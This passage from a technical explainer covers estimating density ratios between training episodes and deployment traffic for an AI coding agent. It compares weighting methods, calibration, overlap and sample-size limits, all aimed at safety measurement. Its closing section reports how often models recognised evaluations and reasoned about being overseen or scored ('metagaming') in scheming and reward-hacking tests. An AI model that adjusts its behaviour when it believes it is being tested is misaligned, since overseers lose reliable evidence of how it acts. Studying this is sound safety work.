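Raw text is even worse, because someone must first choose how to represent it as numbers. Word counts give tens of thousands of coordinates, most of them zero for any one request, and two requests for the same edit can have few words in common. Embeddings solve part of the problem, because the distances between them vary more than the distances between random points. But each context still has 384 numbers, so it may still be worth reducing them to a few dozen before using kernels.

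Menon and Ong's second experiment on real data comes closest to this situation. They represented Amazon reviews as counts of up to 30,000 words, then reduced each review to 100 numbers. They trained a linear model on 3,000 labelled book reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and tested it on electronics reviews. They compared several losses for weighting the book reviews, all using the same 100 numbers and no kernels. The error is one minus the AUROC, averaged over 25 runs.

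| Loss used for the weights | Error |
| --- | --- |
| No weights | 0.158 |
| KLIEP | 0.150 |
| LSIF | 0.150 |
| uLSIF | 0.137 |
| Logistic | 0.132 |
| Squared error on the class label | 0.131 |
| Exponential | 0.202 |

Logistic regression reduced the error by about a sixth, three times as much as KLIEP. Its lead over uLSIF is small compared with the variation between runs. The exponential loss, which had been the best in a one-dimensional simulation in the same paper, gave a much higher error than using no weights. Menon and Ong used the same fixed penalty for every loss instead of tuning each one, so some of these differences may arise because the penalty suited some losses better than others. The experiment also compares two kinds of product review, which is quite different from comparing training environments with deployment traffic.

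The form of the model may be part of the explanation. Without kernels, KLIEP and LSIF make the ratio itself a linear function of the features, so the coefficients must be chosen to keep it from going negative on any review. Logistic regression makes the log of the ratio linear, so the ratio is always positive and the effects of several weak clues can multiply. If a vague request is three times as common in deployment as in training, a missing test suite is twice as common, and the two occur independently in each setting, then reviews with both have a ratio of 6, which logistic regression can represent exactly.

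### Neural networks and runaway losses

A neural network can replace the kernels. It outputs a positive number g(x) for each context and is trained to minimise ½ · E_train[g²] − E_deploy[g]. If the network is flexible enough to memorise both samples, this loss has no lower limit. The network can output almost 0 for every training context and 1,000 for every deployment context, for a loss of about −1,000, and replacing 1,000 with 1,000,000 lowers the loss further. KLIEP has the same weakness, because the network can give memorised deployment contexts any ratio while keeping the training average at 1. A classifier's log loss can't fall below zero, but memorisation still ruins the classifier's probabilities.

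Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this problem train-loss hacking and correct it with an assumed upper limit R on the true ratio. If p_deploy is never more than R times p_train, then E_train[g²] must be at least E_deploy[g²]/R. For least squares, the loss can therefore be written as two parts:

( ½ · E_train[g²] − E_deploy[g²] / 2R ) + E_deploy[ g² / 2R − g ]

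The part in round brackets can't be negative for the true distributions, so a negative estimate from the data is a sign of overfitting. The correction replaces it with zero. The second part has its minimum, −R/2, at g = R. With R = 20, the memorising network that outputs 1,000 now has a loss of 24,000 instead of −1,000.

This removes the reward for ever larger outputs, but a network that outputs 0 on training contexts and R on deployment contexts still reaches the lowest possible loss, so cross-fitting and a held-out score are still necessary. The developer also has to guess R, and a guess that is too low flattens the ratio in the situations that training underrepresents most.

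### Choosing a method for agent data

Logistic regression on an embedding is the best starting point for most developers. It did well on the reviews, ordinary software can fit and tune it, and its probabilities are easy to check against observed frequencies. Most of the evidence for KLIEP and uLSIF comes from data with no more than about 20 numerical inputs, so these methods make more sense if the developer describes each context by a short list of attributes, such as the number of files, the length of the request and the permissions of the tools.

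uLSIF has one practical advantage that the early papers don't discuss. H depends only on the training contexts and h only on deployment traffic. If a developer keeps the centres fixed, updating the weights for a new week of traffic takes only a new h, which is a list of 100 averages. The same applies to measuring uncertainty by redrawing whole users at random, since every redraw reuses the same inverse of H + λI. A classifier would need a new fit each time. If the log contains oversampled records, the developer can correct for their sampling rates by making h a weighted average.

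There is also a way to compare all these methods on the developer's own data, without knowing the true ratio. The least-squares score

½ · (average of r̂² over held-out training contexts) − (average of r̂ over held-out deployment contexts)

works for any estimate, whether it comes from a classifier, KLIEP or a network. On average it equals half the mean squared error of the weights minus a constant that is the same for every method, so the lowest score wins. In the example with two kernels, the correct ratios score −0.68 and the flattened ones, 0.67 and 1.33, score −0.64. A few large weights can make the score noisy, so it is worth repeating the comparison on several splits by user and environment.

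However, the score is insensitive to errors on oversampled hazards. In the coding agent's training mix, 20% of contexts call for a potentially destructive command, and their true ratio is 0.005. An estimate of 0.05 is ten times too high but worsens the score by only 0.0002. Log loss is far more sensitive to errors at such small ratios, which is a reason to take the weights for deliberately oversampled hazards from a classifier even if uLSIF has the better overall score. For uses that are common in deployment but rare in training, uLSIF is a useful check on the classifier. If uLSIF gives a weight of 12 where the classifier gives 4, the developer should read those episodes before using either number.

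## How accurate must the classifier's probabilities be?

The accuracy a developer needs depends on η. When η is around 0.5, an error of one percentage point changes the weight by about 4%. When η is close to 0 or 1, a similar error can halve the weight or multiply it by ten.

### Why errors near 0 and 1 grow

The weight is proportional to the odds, η/(1−η), whose derivative with respect to η is 1/(1−η)². Dividing this by the odds gives the relative error in the weight for a small error Δη:

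Δw / w ≈ Δη / [η · (1 − η)]

The denominator, η(1 − η), is 0.25 at η = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at η = 0.99. For larger errors, it is better to compare the odds directly. The odds are 99 at η = 0.99 and 999 at η = 0.999, so with the coding example's sample-size factor of 0.25, the weights are about 25 and 250. Near zero, potentially destructive commands should get an η of about 0.02. If the classifier outputs 0.01 instead, their weight falls from about 0.005 to 0.0025.

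The table gives the outputs that keep a weight within a factor of 1.2 of its correct value.

| Correct η | Correct odds | Acceptable outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.0164 to 0.0234 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.455 to 0.545 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.769 to 0.828 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.9880 to 0.9917 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.9988 to 0.9992 |

Errors in outputs near 1 distort averages the most. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 training episodes have a correct η of 0.99. They should carry about 5% of the total weight, but if the classifier outputs 0.999 for them, they carry about a third. Halving the weight of episodes with destructive commands hardly changes the predicted overall failure rate, which stays at about 2.8%, but it halves the predicted rate of failures that involve destructive commands, from 3 in 10,000 episodes to 1.5. That rate may be the number the developer cares about most.

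Theoretical results do not guarantee that a modest amount of data is enough for this. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of weights from logistic regression. They assume that both distributions belong to the same exponential family, and their method discards examples whose estimated ratio is above a threshold. Even with these restrictions, the number of samples that guarantees an average accurate to within ε grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error could take 256 times as much data. This is an upper bound, so real problems may need far less.

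### What accuracy and AUROC miss

Suppose that an overconfident classifier squares the correct odds in the coding example.

| Kind of context | Correct η | Correct weight | Overconfident η | Resulting weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine edit | 0.857 | 1.5 | 0.973 | 9 |
| Network request | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.797 | 0.98 |
| Potentially destructive command | 0.0196 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

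Both classifiers label 83.9% of the records correctly, because squaring the odds never moves them across 1. Both also have an AUROC of 0.66. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair. But the overconfident classifier's weights average 5.6 instead of 1. Even after the developer divides the weights by that average, network requests make up 3.5% of the weighted data instead of 9.9%, and the predicted failure rate is 2.3% instead of 2.8%.

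### Recovering the ratio from a score

A classifier with the right ranking and the wrong probabilities is fairly easy to repair. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove that if a score s(x) always rises with the true ratio, then

r(x) = p_deploy(s(x)) / p_train(s(x))

The right-hand side compares two distributions of a single number, and a developer can estimate each distribution with a histogram. If 3% of held-out deployment contexts and 1% of held-out training contexts have scores in a narrow band, the ratio in that band is 3. Because the histograms use shares rather than counts, the developer needs no sample-size factor.

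Usually the ranking is imperfect too. The histograms then give the average ratio of the training contexts in each score band, by the same identity that applies to coarse features. They can't recover differences between contexts that the score doesn't capture. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that calibration is possible even when the classifier's own ratio is a poor approximation.

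Cranmer and colleagues had particle physics in mind, where researchers compare collision data with simulations. They tested the idea on a known ratio, between two mixtures of bell curves that differed only in a 5% component, and trained a neural network and a random forest to tell samples from the two mixtures apart. In their plots, calibrating with histograms brought the estimated ratios closer to the exact curve. The random forest left visible artefacts because its output changes in steps, which gives different inputs the same score.

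### Four ways to recalibrate

Histograms need many records in every band. The usual alternatives fit a curve from the classifier's raw output to a corrected probability, using held-out contexts and their domain labels. If o is the raw odds, the corrected odds are:

| Method | Corrected odds | Behavior at the extremes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | o^(1/T) | With T above 1, moves very high and very low odds towards 1 |
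| Platt scaling | e^b · o^a | Does the same when a is below 1, and also multiplies all odds by a constant |
| Beta calibration | e^c · η^a / (1−η)^b | Adjusts the two ends by different amounts |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | Is flat at each end and can reach zero or infinity |

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, so it needs the least data. In the overconfident example, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds and restores every weight. But temperature scaling leaves odds of 1 unchanged, and odds of 1 are neutral only when the two samples are the same size. In the coding example, a context that gives no evidence of its origin should have odds of 4 and a weight of 1. With T = 2, its odds become 2 and its weight 0.5. A developer with unequal samples should therefore balance the classes during fitting or use Platt scaling, which has a constant that can correct the overall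 level of the odds.

Temperature, Platt and beta scaling never turn a probability strictly between 0 and 1 into exactly 0 or 1. However, data in the middle of the scale mostly determines their parameters, and small errors in those parameters have larger effects on the odds near the ends. If Platt scaling raises the odds to the power of 1.1 when the correct power is 1, odds of 4 become 4.6, but odds of 999 become about 1,990. Beta calibration can correct overconfidence at one end without changing the other end as much, but it requires fitting a third parameter.

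Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability rises with the score. It sorts the held-out contexts by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher score has the lower share of deployment records. Each group's share becomes its corrected probability. If the lowest group contains only training contexts, their corrected η is 0 and they get no weight. This can easily happen to a rare hazard. If the expected number of deployment records of the hazard in the held-out data is one, there is a 37% chance that there are none.

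A top group with only deployment records has the opposite problem, because any new training context that scores in this range gets an infinite weight. Afrin and Shihab clip their isotonic outputs to between one in a million and one minus one in a million. This clipping would be nearly useless for a domain classifier, because the largest weight in the coding example would still be about 250,000. A safer approach is to merge the groups at each end of the score range until they contain a reasonable number of records from both sides.

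Another option is to change the loss that isotonic regression minimises. Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, do this for medical and social studies that weight each person by one over the estimated probability of the treatment they received. With "training" in place of a treatment, that weight is 1/(1−η), or one plus the odds, so it becomes unstable where the odds do. Their loss targets error in the weights rather than in the probabilities. Zellinger's losses do too, but van der Laan and colleagues correct the classifier after it has been trained. They report better estimates of treatment effects from methods that combine weights with a model of the outcome.

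Recalibration doesn't remove the noise from fitting the classifier on one particular sample. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* warns that a few weights can become extreme when one sample is much larger than the other. It proposes training several classifiers on random resamples with equal numbers from each side, then averaging the logarithms of their ratios. If three classifiers estimate ratios of 2, 2 and 50 for the same context, the ordinary average is 18, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 5.8. This method reduces large weights, so the developer should check the mean weight again afterwards.

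### How good is the evidence for recalibration?

*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) used calibrated neural networks to tell computer-generated data from real data. Weighting the generated data by the resulting ratios brought its averages closer to the real ones. With one image generator, weights that summed to 1 reduced the mean squared error of 2,048 image statistics from 0.0116 to 0.0046. The same weights before normalisation raised the error to 0.0257, so their overall scale was probably wrong even though the classifier was calibrated.

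They also predicted how well simulated robots would perform, using a learned model of the robots' physics. They estimated a ratio for each step and weighted each 100-step episode by the product of its ratios. The weighting roughly halved the prediction error across three robots. For one robot, the true score was 36.7, the unweighted prediction was 100.4 and the weighted prediction was 25.7. Multiplying ratios makes calibration even more important, because a constant 1% error per step changes the weight of a 100-step episode by a factor of 2.7.

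Grover and colleagues calibrated every classifier, so their results support using calibrated classifiers but don't show how much calibration helped. Cranmer and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated ratios, but on artificial data with one input.

Afrin and Shihab compared recalibration methods on a different kind of probability, a language-model judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. They fitted each method on one kind of task, such as mathematics or summarisation, and tested it on another. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight judges. The error is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). It averaged 0.414 before recalibration.

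| Method | Average change in error | Transfers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta calibration | −0.046 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably did best because each fit used only 24 answers, too few for the more flexible methods. A developer with 50,000 records has enough overall but may have too few at extreme probabilities, where one kind of record is rare. In the last row, a small amount of data from the new task helped more than a better curve from the old one, which suggests refitting a domain classifier's calibration whenever traffic changes.

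None of these studies compares training environments with deployment traffic. The main reasons to recalibrate a domain classifier are that the mathematical argument for it is fairly strong and that it takes little computation.

### A calibrated average can hide a wrong hazard

Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 pooled records involve deleting files that have no backup. Half come from training and half from deployment, so the correct odds are 1 and the correct weight is 0.25. If the classifier gives these records odds of 10, their weight is 2.5, which is ten times too high. This error adds only 0.0004 to the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, a common summary of calibration, and raises the mean weight from 1 to about 1.006. A calibration plot would also mix these records with thousands of others that have similar scores.

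*Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) shows that no efficient method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the ratio for every context without further assumptions. The argument uses a cryptographic generator, whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random strings. Suppose the training data consists of random strings. If the deployment data does too, every ratio is 1. If the deployment data is instead the generator's output, which covers only a tiny fraction of all strings, the ratios of those strings are enormous. No efficient algorithm can tell from samples which case it is in, so none can tell which ratios are right.

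Gopalan and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy over a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. A weak version, multi-accuracy, requires each group's share of the weighted training data to match its share of deployment. A classifier can meet this requirement and still make large errors within a group. In the earlier example, routine edits had a ratio of 0.3 with a precise specification and 2.7 without one, and each type made up half of the routine edits in training. If a classifier swapped the two weights, the average weight for routine edits would still be correct, at 1.5.

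Multicalibration further requires that, among contexts given the same weight, the average true ratio within each group be close to that weight. The swapped weights fail this requirement because the routine edits with a weight of 2.7 have a true ratio of 0.3.

To find such weights, Gopalan and colleagues divide all contexts into cells and give every context in a cell the same weight, the cell's share of deployment divided by its share of training. The procedure is:

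1. Start with one cell that contains everything.
2. Search for a group whose share of some cell differs between training and deployment by more than a tolerance α. A classifier that is slightly better than chance is enough for this search.
3. Split the cell into the contexts that belong to the group and those that don't.
4. Merge cells with similar weights when there are too many, and set aside cells with extremely large or small weights.
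5. Repeat until the search finds no more such groups.

Suppose that network requests and destructive commands start in the same cell of the coding example. The cell holds 40% of the training data and 10% of the deployment traffic, so both get a weight of 0.25. Destructive commands make up half of the cell's training data but only 1% of its deployment traffic. The procedure therefore splits the cell and assigns the correct weights of 0.495 to network requests and 0.005 to destructive commands.

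The guarantee is weakest for groups that are rare in training. If S is a cell and C a group, the weight can differ from the group's true average ratio within that cell by up to

α · p_deploy(S) / p_train(C and S)

where each p is a share of all contexts. For a cell with 60% of deployment, a group with 0.1% of training and α = 0.01, the permitted error is 6, which is useless when most weights are near 1. Oversampled hazards have a large share of training, so the bound can be much tighter for them.

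The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but a developer can apply its main idea without the full algorithm. The developer first lists the attributes that matter for safety, such as whether the agent can delete files, whether a backup exists and whose data the task touches. They then sort contexts into bands by weight and, within each band, compare each attribute's share in training with its share in deployment. A large difference means the weights are wrong for that attribute, even if the classifier is well calibrated overall.

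### How many hazards does the sample contain?

Better calibration can't make up for missing data. The coding example has 40 destructive commands in its deployment records and 2,000 in training. If the records are independent, the relative standard error of their estimated ratio is approximately

√(1/40 + 1/2,000) ≈ 16%

so a 95% interval around 0.005 runs from about 0.0037 to 0.0068. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 deployment records, and adding more training episodes would hardly reduce it. If the 40 records came from only ten users, each of whom made the same request four times, the standard error would be about 32%.

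If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 deployment contexts, a sample of 40,000 records contains 0.4 examples on average. There is a 67% chance of finding none, in which case the data is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as about 7.5 in 100,000. If the sample contains one example, the estimated rate is 2.5 in 100,000, which is two and a half times too high. A standard error of 16% would take about 4 million records, or a screen that samples suspected hazards at a higher rate.

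A classifier still returns a confident-looking number for such hazards because it extrapolates from similar contexts. The number may be a reasonable guess, but the developer should treat it as an assumption rather than a measurement.

### Checks to run before using the weights

Each check below uses data held out from both fitting and recalibrating the classifier. The pass criteria are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

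| Check | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Mean weight on held-out training contexts, before normalisation | Within two standard errors of 1 |
| Weighted training average of each feature, compared with its deployment average | Difference within two standard errors for every feature on a list fixed in advance |
| A fresh classifier that compares weighted training contexts with deployment contexts | AUROC no further from 0.5 than chance explains, while the same type of classifier clearly separates the unweighted data |
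| Weighted share of each hazard, compared with a hand-labelled sample of deployment | Within the 95% interval of the hand-labelled rate |

With 2,000 held-out training episodes, the coding agent's mean weight has a standard error of about 0.014, so a value between 0.97 and 1.03 passes. However, the mean weight is almost useless for checking hazards with tiny weights. If destructive commands have half their correct weight, the mean falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

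Averaging 1/w over deployment contexts is a better test of small weights. Since 1/w is the density ratio with training and deployment swapped, this average should be 1 if every training situation also occurs in deployment. Halving the weight of destructive commands raises the average to 1.2. With 8,000 held-out deployment records, the standard error is about 0.07, so this check would probably detect the mistake.

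Some features matter more than others in the second check. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) defines a feature's imbalance as its weighted average in the source data minus its average in the target data. If the feature is the agent's failure rate, the imbalance equals the bias in the predicted deployment failure rate. The true failure rate in deployment is unknown, but a developer can train a model to predict failure from the context and use its prediction as the feature. The paper also adjusts the weights until the chosen imbalances are zero or within a tolerance. The features used in that adjustment can no longer test the weights, so it helps to leave some features out of it.

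Cranmer and colleagues proposed the check with a fresh classifier and tested it on artificial data with five inputs and a known ratio. It revealed errors both when the original classifier was poorly trained and when it was poorly calibrated. When the original was well trained and well calibrated, the result was almost the same as with the exact ratio. The comparison on unweighted data is essential because a weak fresh classifier would score near 0.5 whatever the weights were. But the check misses errors in the weights of rare groups. If the weight of destructive commands were ten times too high, they would make up about 1% of the weighted data instead of 0.1%, and this error alone would raise the AUROC only to about 0.505.

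That is why the hand-labelled check matters most for safety. If people find 40 destructive commands in a random sample of 40,000 deployment contexts, the 95% interval for the true share is about 0.07% to 0.14%, so a weighted share of 1% clearly fails the check. Oversampling suspected hazards, as described earlier, would greatly reduce the number of labels needed. People should do the labelling, because a language model that also supplied the classifier's features could make the same mistakes in both.

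The list omits the effective sample size because a high value can accompany useless weights. In their study of judges, Afrin and Shihab also trained a domain classifier to tell the questions of two tasks apart. They used logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, capped the largest weights and divided the weights by their mean. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24, so the weights were almost equal. Platt scaling had the same average error, 0.362, with and without these weights.

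The domain classifier's median AUROC was 1.0. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the tasks shared almost no vocabulary, so the difference was too large for weighting to correct. This seems plausible for pairs such as mathematics and summarisation. But they had only 40 texts for each classifier and did not use cross-fitting, so memorisation could also explain part of the result. Weighting did cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256 on artificial data, but that shift depended only on the judge's score, which is much easier to model than text. They compared benchmark tasks rather than training environments and deployment traffic, but a high AUROC and a high effective sample size could also occur together in agent data. A developer should therefore check the domain classifier's AUROC before relying on a high effective sample size.

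## What goes wrong when training and deployment barely overlap?

Even exact importance weights can fail when training and deployment barely overlap. The weights change how much each training episode counts, but they can't add episodes that training lacks. If only a handful of training episodes resemble typical deployment traffic, weighting leaves very little usable data. Poor overlap also makes the weights harder to estimate, because samples that are very easy to separate contain little information about the size of the ratio.

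### Situations that occur on only one side

Suppose that 2% of the coding agent's real tasks are database migrations and that no training environment contains one. The ratio for a migration is infinite, but no training episode receives that weight. The ratios for all other tasks fall by 2%, so their relative sizes don't change. The effective sample size therefore stays at about 7,150, and the normalised weights still give a predicted failure rate of 2.8%. If the agent fails on 30% of migrations, the true overall rate is 3.4%.

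The weighted training data barely shows the gap. Before normalisation, the mean weight is 0.98 instead of 1, but with 2,000 held-out episodes that is within two standard errors of 1. If the missing situation were a hazard that made up 0.1% of deployment, the mean would be 0.999. KLIEP removes even this small difference, because it forces the mean to equal 1. The gap is visible only in the deployment records, where a good classifier assigns migrations an η close to 1.

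Situations that occur only in training just waste data. If 60% of the training episodes are programming puzzles that no user requests, the effective sample size can't exceed 40% of the total.

### Thin overlap between two Gaussians

Overlap is thin when every deployment situation also occurs in training, but some that are common in deployment are very rare in training. A few training episodes then receive nearly all the weight.

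A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Let one number x describe each context, such as how vague the request is. In training, x follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment, it follows the same curve shifted by δ. Then

r(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

E_train[r²] = exp(δ²)

In a large sample of n episodes, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw² is about n / E_train[r²] = n · exp(−δ²). The best possible AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

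| δ | Best possible AUROC | Effective share of the data | Effective sample from 10,000 episodes | Episodes with x above δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 37% | 3,680 | 1,590 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 13 |

Half of deployment traffic lies above x = δ, so the episodes in the last column should carry half of the total weight. The effective sample is about 150 times smaller at an AUROC of 0.98 than at 0.92.

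With δ = 3, a developer who computes the effective sample size from the observed weights of 10,000 training episodes will usually get a few dozen instead of 1.2. The estimate is too high because the average of r² depends mostly on contexts near x = 6, which training produces about once in a billion episodes. The largest x among 10,000 episodes is typically about 3.8. About a fifth of deployment lies beyond that value, in a region where the sample has no episodes.

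This link between AUROC and sample size holds only for Gaussians with equal variance. Suppose that 90% of training consists of tasks that no user requests, while the other 10% has the same mix of tasks as deployment. The best possible classifier then has an AUROC of 0.95. In the Gaussian model, that AUROC implies an effective sample size of 0.45% of the training data, but here it is 10%.

The Gaussian model can also be too optimistic. If both distributions have the same mean but deployment has twice the standard deviation, the best possible AUROC is only 0.70. With equal variances, that AUROC would imply an effective sample size of 56% of the data. Here, 10,000 training episodes typically have an effective sample size of only about 1,000, and the percentage keeps shrinking as the sample grows because E_train[r²] is infinite. A formula in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018)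 implies that this expectation is infinite whenever the deployment variance is at least twice the training variance. Something similar could happen with agents, since real requests are probably more varied than tasks that a developer generates from templates.

### How many episodes does weighting need?

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, describe simple cases where weighting fails. They also prove learning guarantees for unbounded weights, without assuming Gaussian distributions, if the second moment, E_train[r²], is bounded. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* points out that real problems often don't meet this condition.

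According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), weighted averages of bounded quantities are accurate if the number of samples is much larger than the second moment of the density ratio, which is about 8,100 for two Gaussians with δ = 3.

That requirement is often stricter than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of training episodes needed is roughly

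exp( E_deploy[log r] )

The exponent is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of deployment from training, measured in nats (natural-log units). The result is most precise when log r varies little among deployment contexts compared with its mean. In the Gaussian model, the divergence is δ²/2, so δ = 3 gives 4.5 nats and requires about 90 episodes. But log r has a standard deviation of 3 in this example, so the real threshold could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,800 episodes.

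This also explains why the typical error may still be moderate when the second moment is infinite, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes. In the example where deployment has twice the standard deviation of training, the divergence is only 0.8 nats.

Describing contexts in more detail can greatly increase the number of episodes that weighting needs, because the divergences of independent features add up and the requirement grows exponentially with their sum. An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis adapts easily to agents. Suppose contexts have 100 independent yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the training contexts and 70% of deployment contexts. One attribute alone has an AUROC of only 0.6. All 100 together have an AUROC of about 0.998 and a divergence of 8.2 nats, so weighting needs roughly 3,700 episodes, or 2.8 million if the requirement is based on the second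 moment. With 200 such attributes, the divergence doubles and the 3,700 rises to about 14 million.

Chatterjee and Diaconis used the same example to test a common way of checking whether a weighted average has converged, which is to compute its standard error from the observed weights. They used sample sizes of up to a million to estimate a quantity whose true value was 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, which wrongly suggested that the average had converged. Nearly all the observed weights were close to zero, and the large ones that would have revealed the problem hadn't appeared yet.

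They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 1%. They also give a case where this fails. Suppose one kind of task makes up half of deployment but only one in 100,000 training episodes. A sample of 10,000 training episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. All the observed weights are then equal, the largest has a share of 0.01%, and the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum. If the ratios were exact, the mean weight would reveal the problem by being 0.5 instead of about 1, but normalising the weights removes this discrepancy.

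### Overlap on the hazard itself

To estimate how often the agent destroys data in deployment, a developer needs to know how well training covers the episodes where this happens, rather than how well it covers deployment overall. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence for a rare event like this is between the deployment episodes that contain it and the whole training mix.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive an exact condition for such an estimate to converge. This condition implies that the expected number of training episodes containing the event must grow without limit. If that number is c, the chance of observing none, and so estimating a rate of exactly zero, is about e^(−c).

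The coding agent's training mix does well by this standard. It contains 2,000 episodes that call for a potentially destructive command, and the agent fails in about 600 of them (30%). If these tasks were only as common in training as in deployment, there would be about 10 such episodes and 3 failures, with a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Oversampling hazards can therefore give good overlap on the tasks where a developer needs it, even if the rest of the training mix matches deployment poorly.

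### When the classifier separates the samples perfectly

So far the weights have been exact, but in practice a classifier has to estimate them. If it can separate the two samples perfectly, making its outputs more extreme always reduces the log loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Something other than the data then has to limit the outputs. In logistic regression, the penalty on large coefficients does this.

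For example, suppose a single feature x equals 1 for every deployment context, −1 for half of the training contexts and −2 for the other half. The two samples are the same size, and the classifier's log-odds are v · x. The developer chooses the v that minimizes the average log loss plus a penalty of ½ · λ · v².

| λ | Odds at x = −1 | Weight at x = −1 relative to x = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
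| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00012 | 8,300 |

Every row uses the same data, and the classifier makes no mistakes in any row. Neither kind of training context occurs in the deployment sample, so there is no evidence that one should get more weight than the other. Their relative weights come entirely from λ and the assumption that log-odds are linear in x.

Cross-validation doesn't solve this. If the classifier also separates the held-out data perfectly, weakening the penalty always raises the held-out likelihood, so choosing λ by the usual rule of maximizing that likelihood gives the most extreme weights available. Recalibration can't help either, because no range of scores contains both training and deployment contexts.

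### The density chasm

Ratio estimates can be badly wrong even with a correct model and plenty of data. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and demonstrates it with two Gaussians that have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. If the broad one were training and the narrow one deployment, nearly all of deployment would fall in a tiny slice of the training range, and 10,000 training contexts would have less than a 1% chance of including one within a millionth of the centre.

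Rhodes and colleagues tested a classifier that had the right mathematical form and only one unknown parameter. They fitted it by searching over a grid, so neither a wrong model nor stuck optimisation could explain a bad fit. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting parameter value was still far from the correct one. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. They saw the same inefficiency with other common losses, so switching away from log loss may not help.

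When training and deployment barely overlap, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio badly. Suppose the correct odds for a group of deployment contexts are a million to one, but the classifier gives a thousand to one. It still labels every context correctly, and its average log loss is only 0.001 higher, but its estimate of the ratio is a thousand times too small. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with two Gaussians in 10 dimensions, where the loss curve becomes flatter around the correct answer as the distributions move apart. On a flat curve, a little sampling noise can move the minimum a long way.

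Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. That figure is a rule of thumb, since the problem also occurs in their example with a very narrow Gaussian, where the divergence is only 13.3 nats. High-dimensional data can reach 20 nats through many small differences. In another test, each pair of correlated variables contributed about half a nat, so 40 pairs reached 20 nats.

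When the KL divergence of deployment from training is 20 nats, Chatterjee and Diaconis's result implies that weighting needs about 500 million training episodes, even with the exact ratio. Estimating the ratio through a series of intermediate distributions, as Rhodes and colleagues propose, improves the estimate but can't reduce the number of episodes needed.

### How separable is agent data?

The most striking published figures come from OpenAI, but they compare deployment with evaluations, not with training environments. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from standard evaluations, real ChatGPT use and a deployment simulated from past conversations. They then used a separate GPT-5.2 call to classify each full transcript as an evaluation or real use. They used another monitor to detect "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

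| Source of transcripts | Share judged to be evaluations | Share with metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
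| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

If a training mix were as recognisable as MonorepoBench, weighting would be nearly hopeless. Suppose a domain classifier used only the detector's yes-or-no answer. Of 10,000 training contexts, 49 would look like real use, and each would get a weight of about 193. Those 49 would carry 95% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 55. A classifier with access to more detail would probably separate training from deployment even better, making the effective sample size smaller still.

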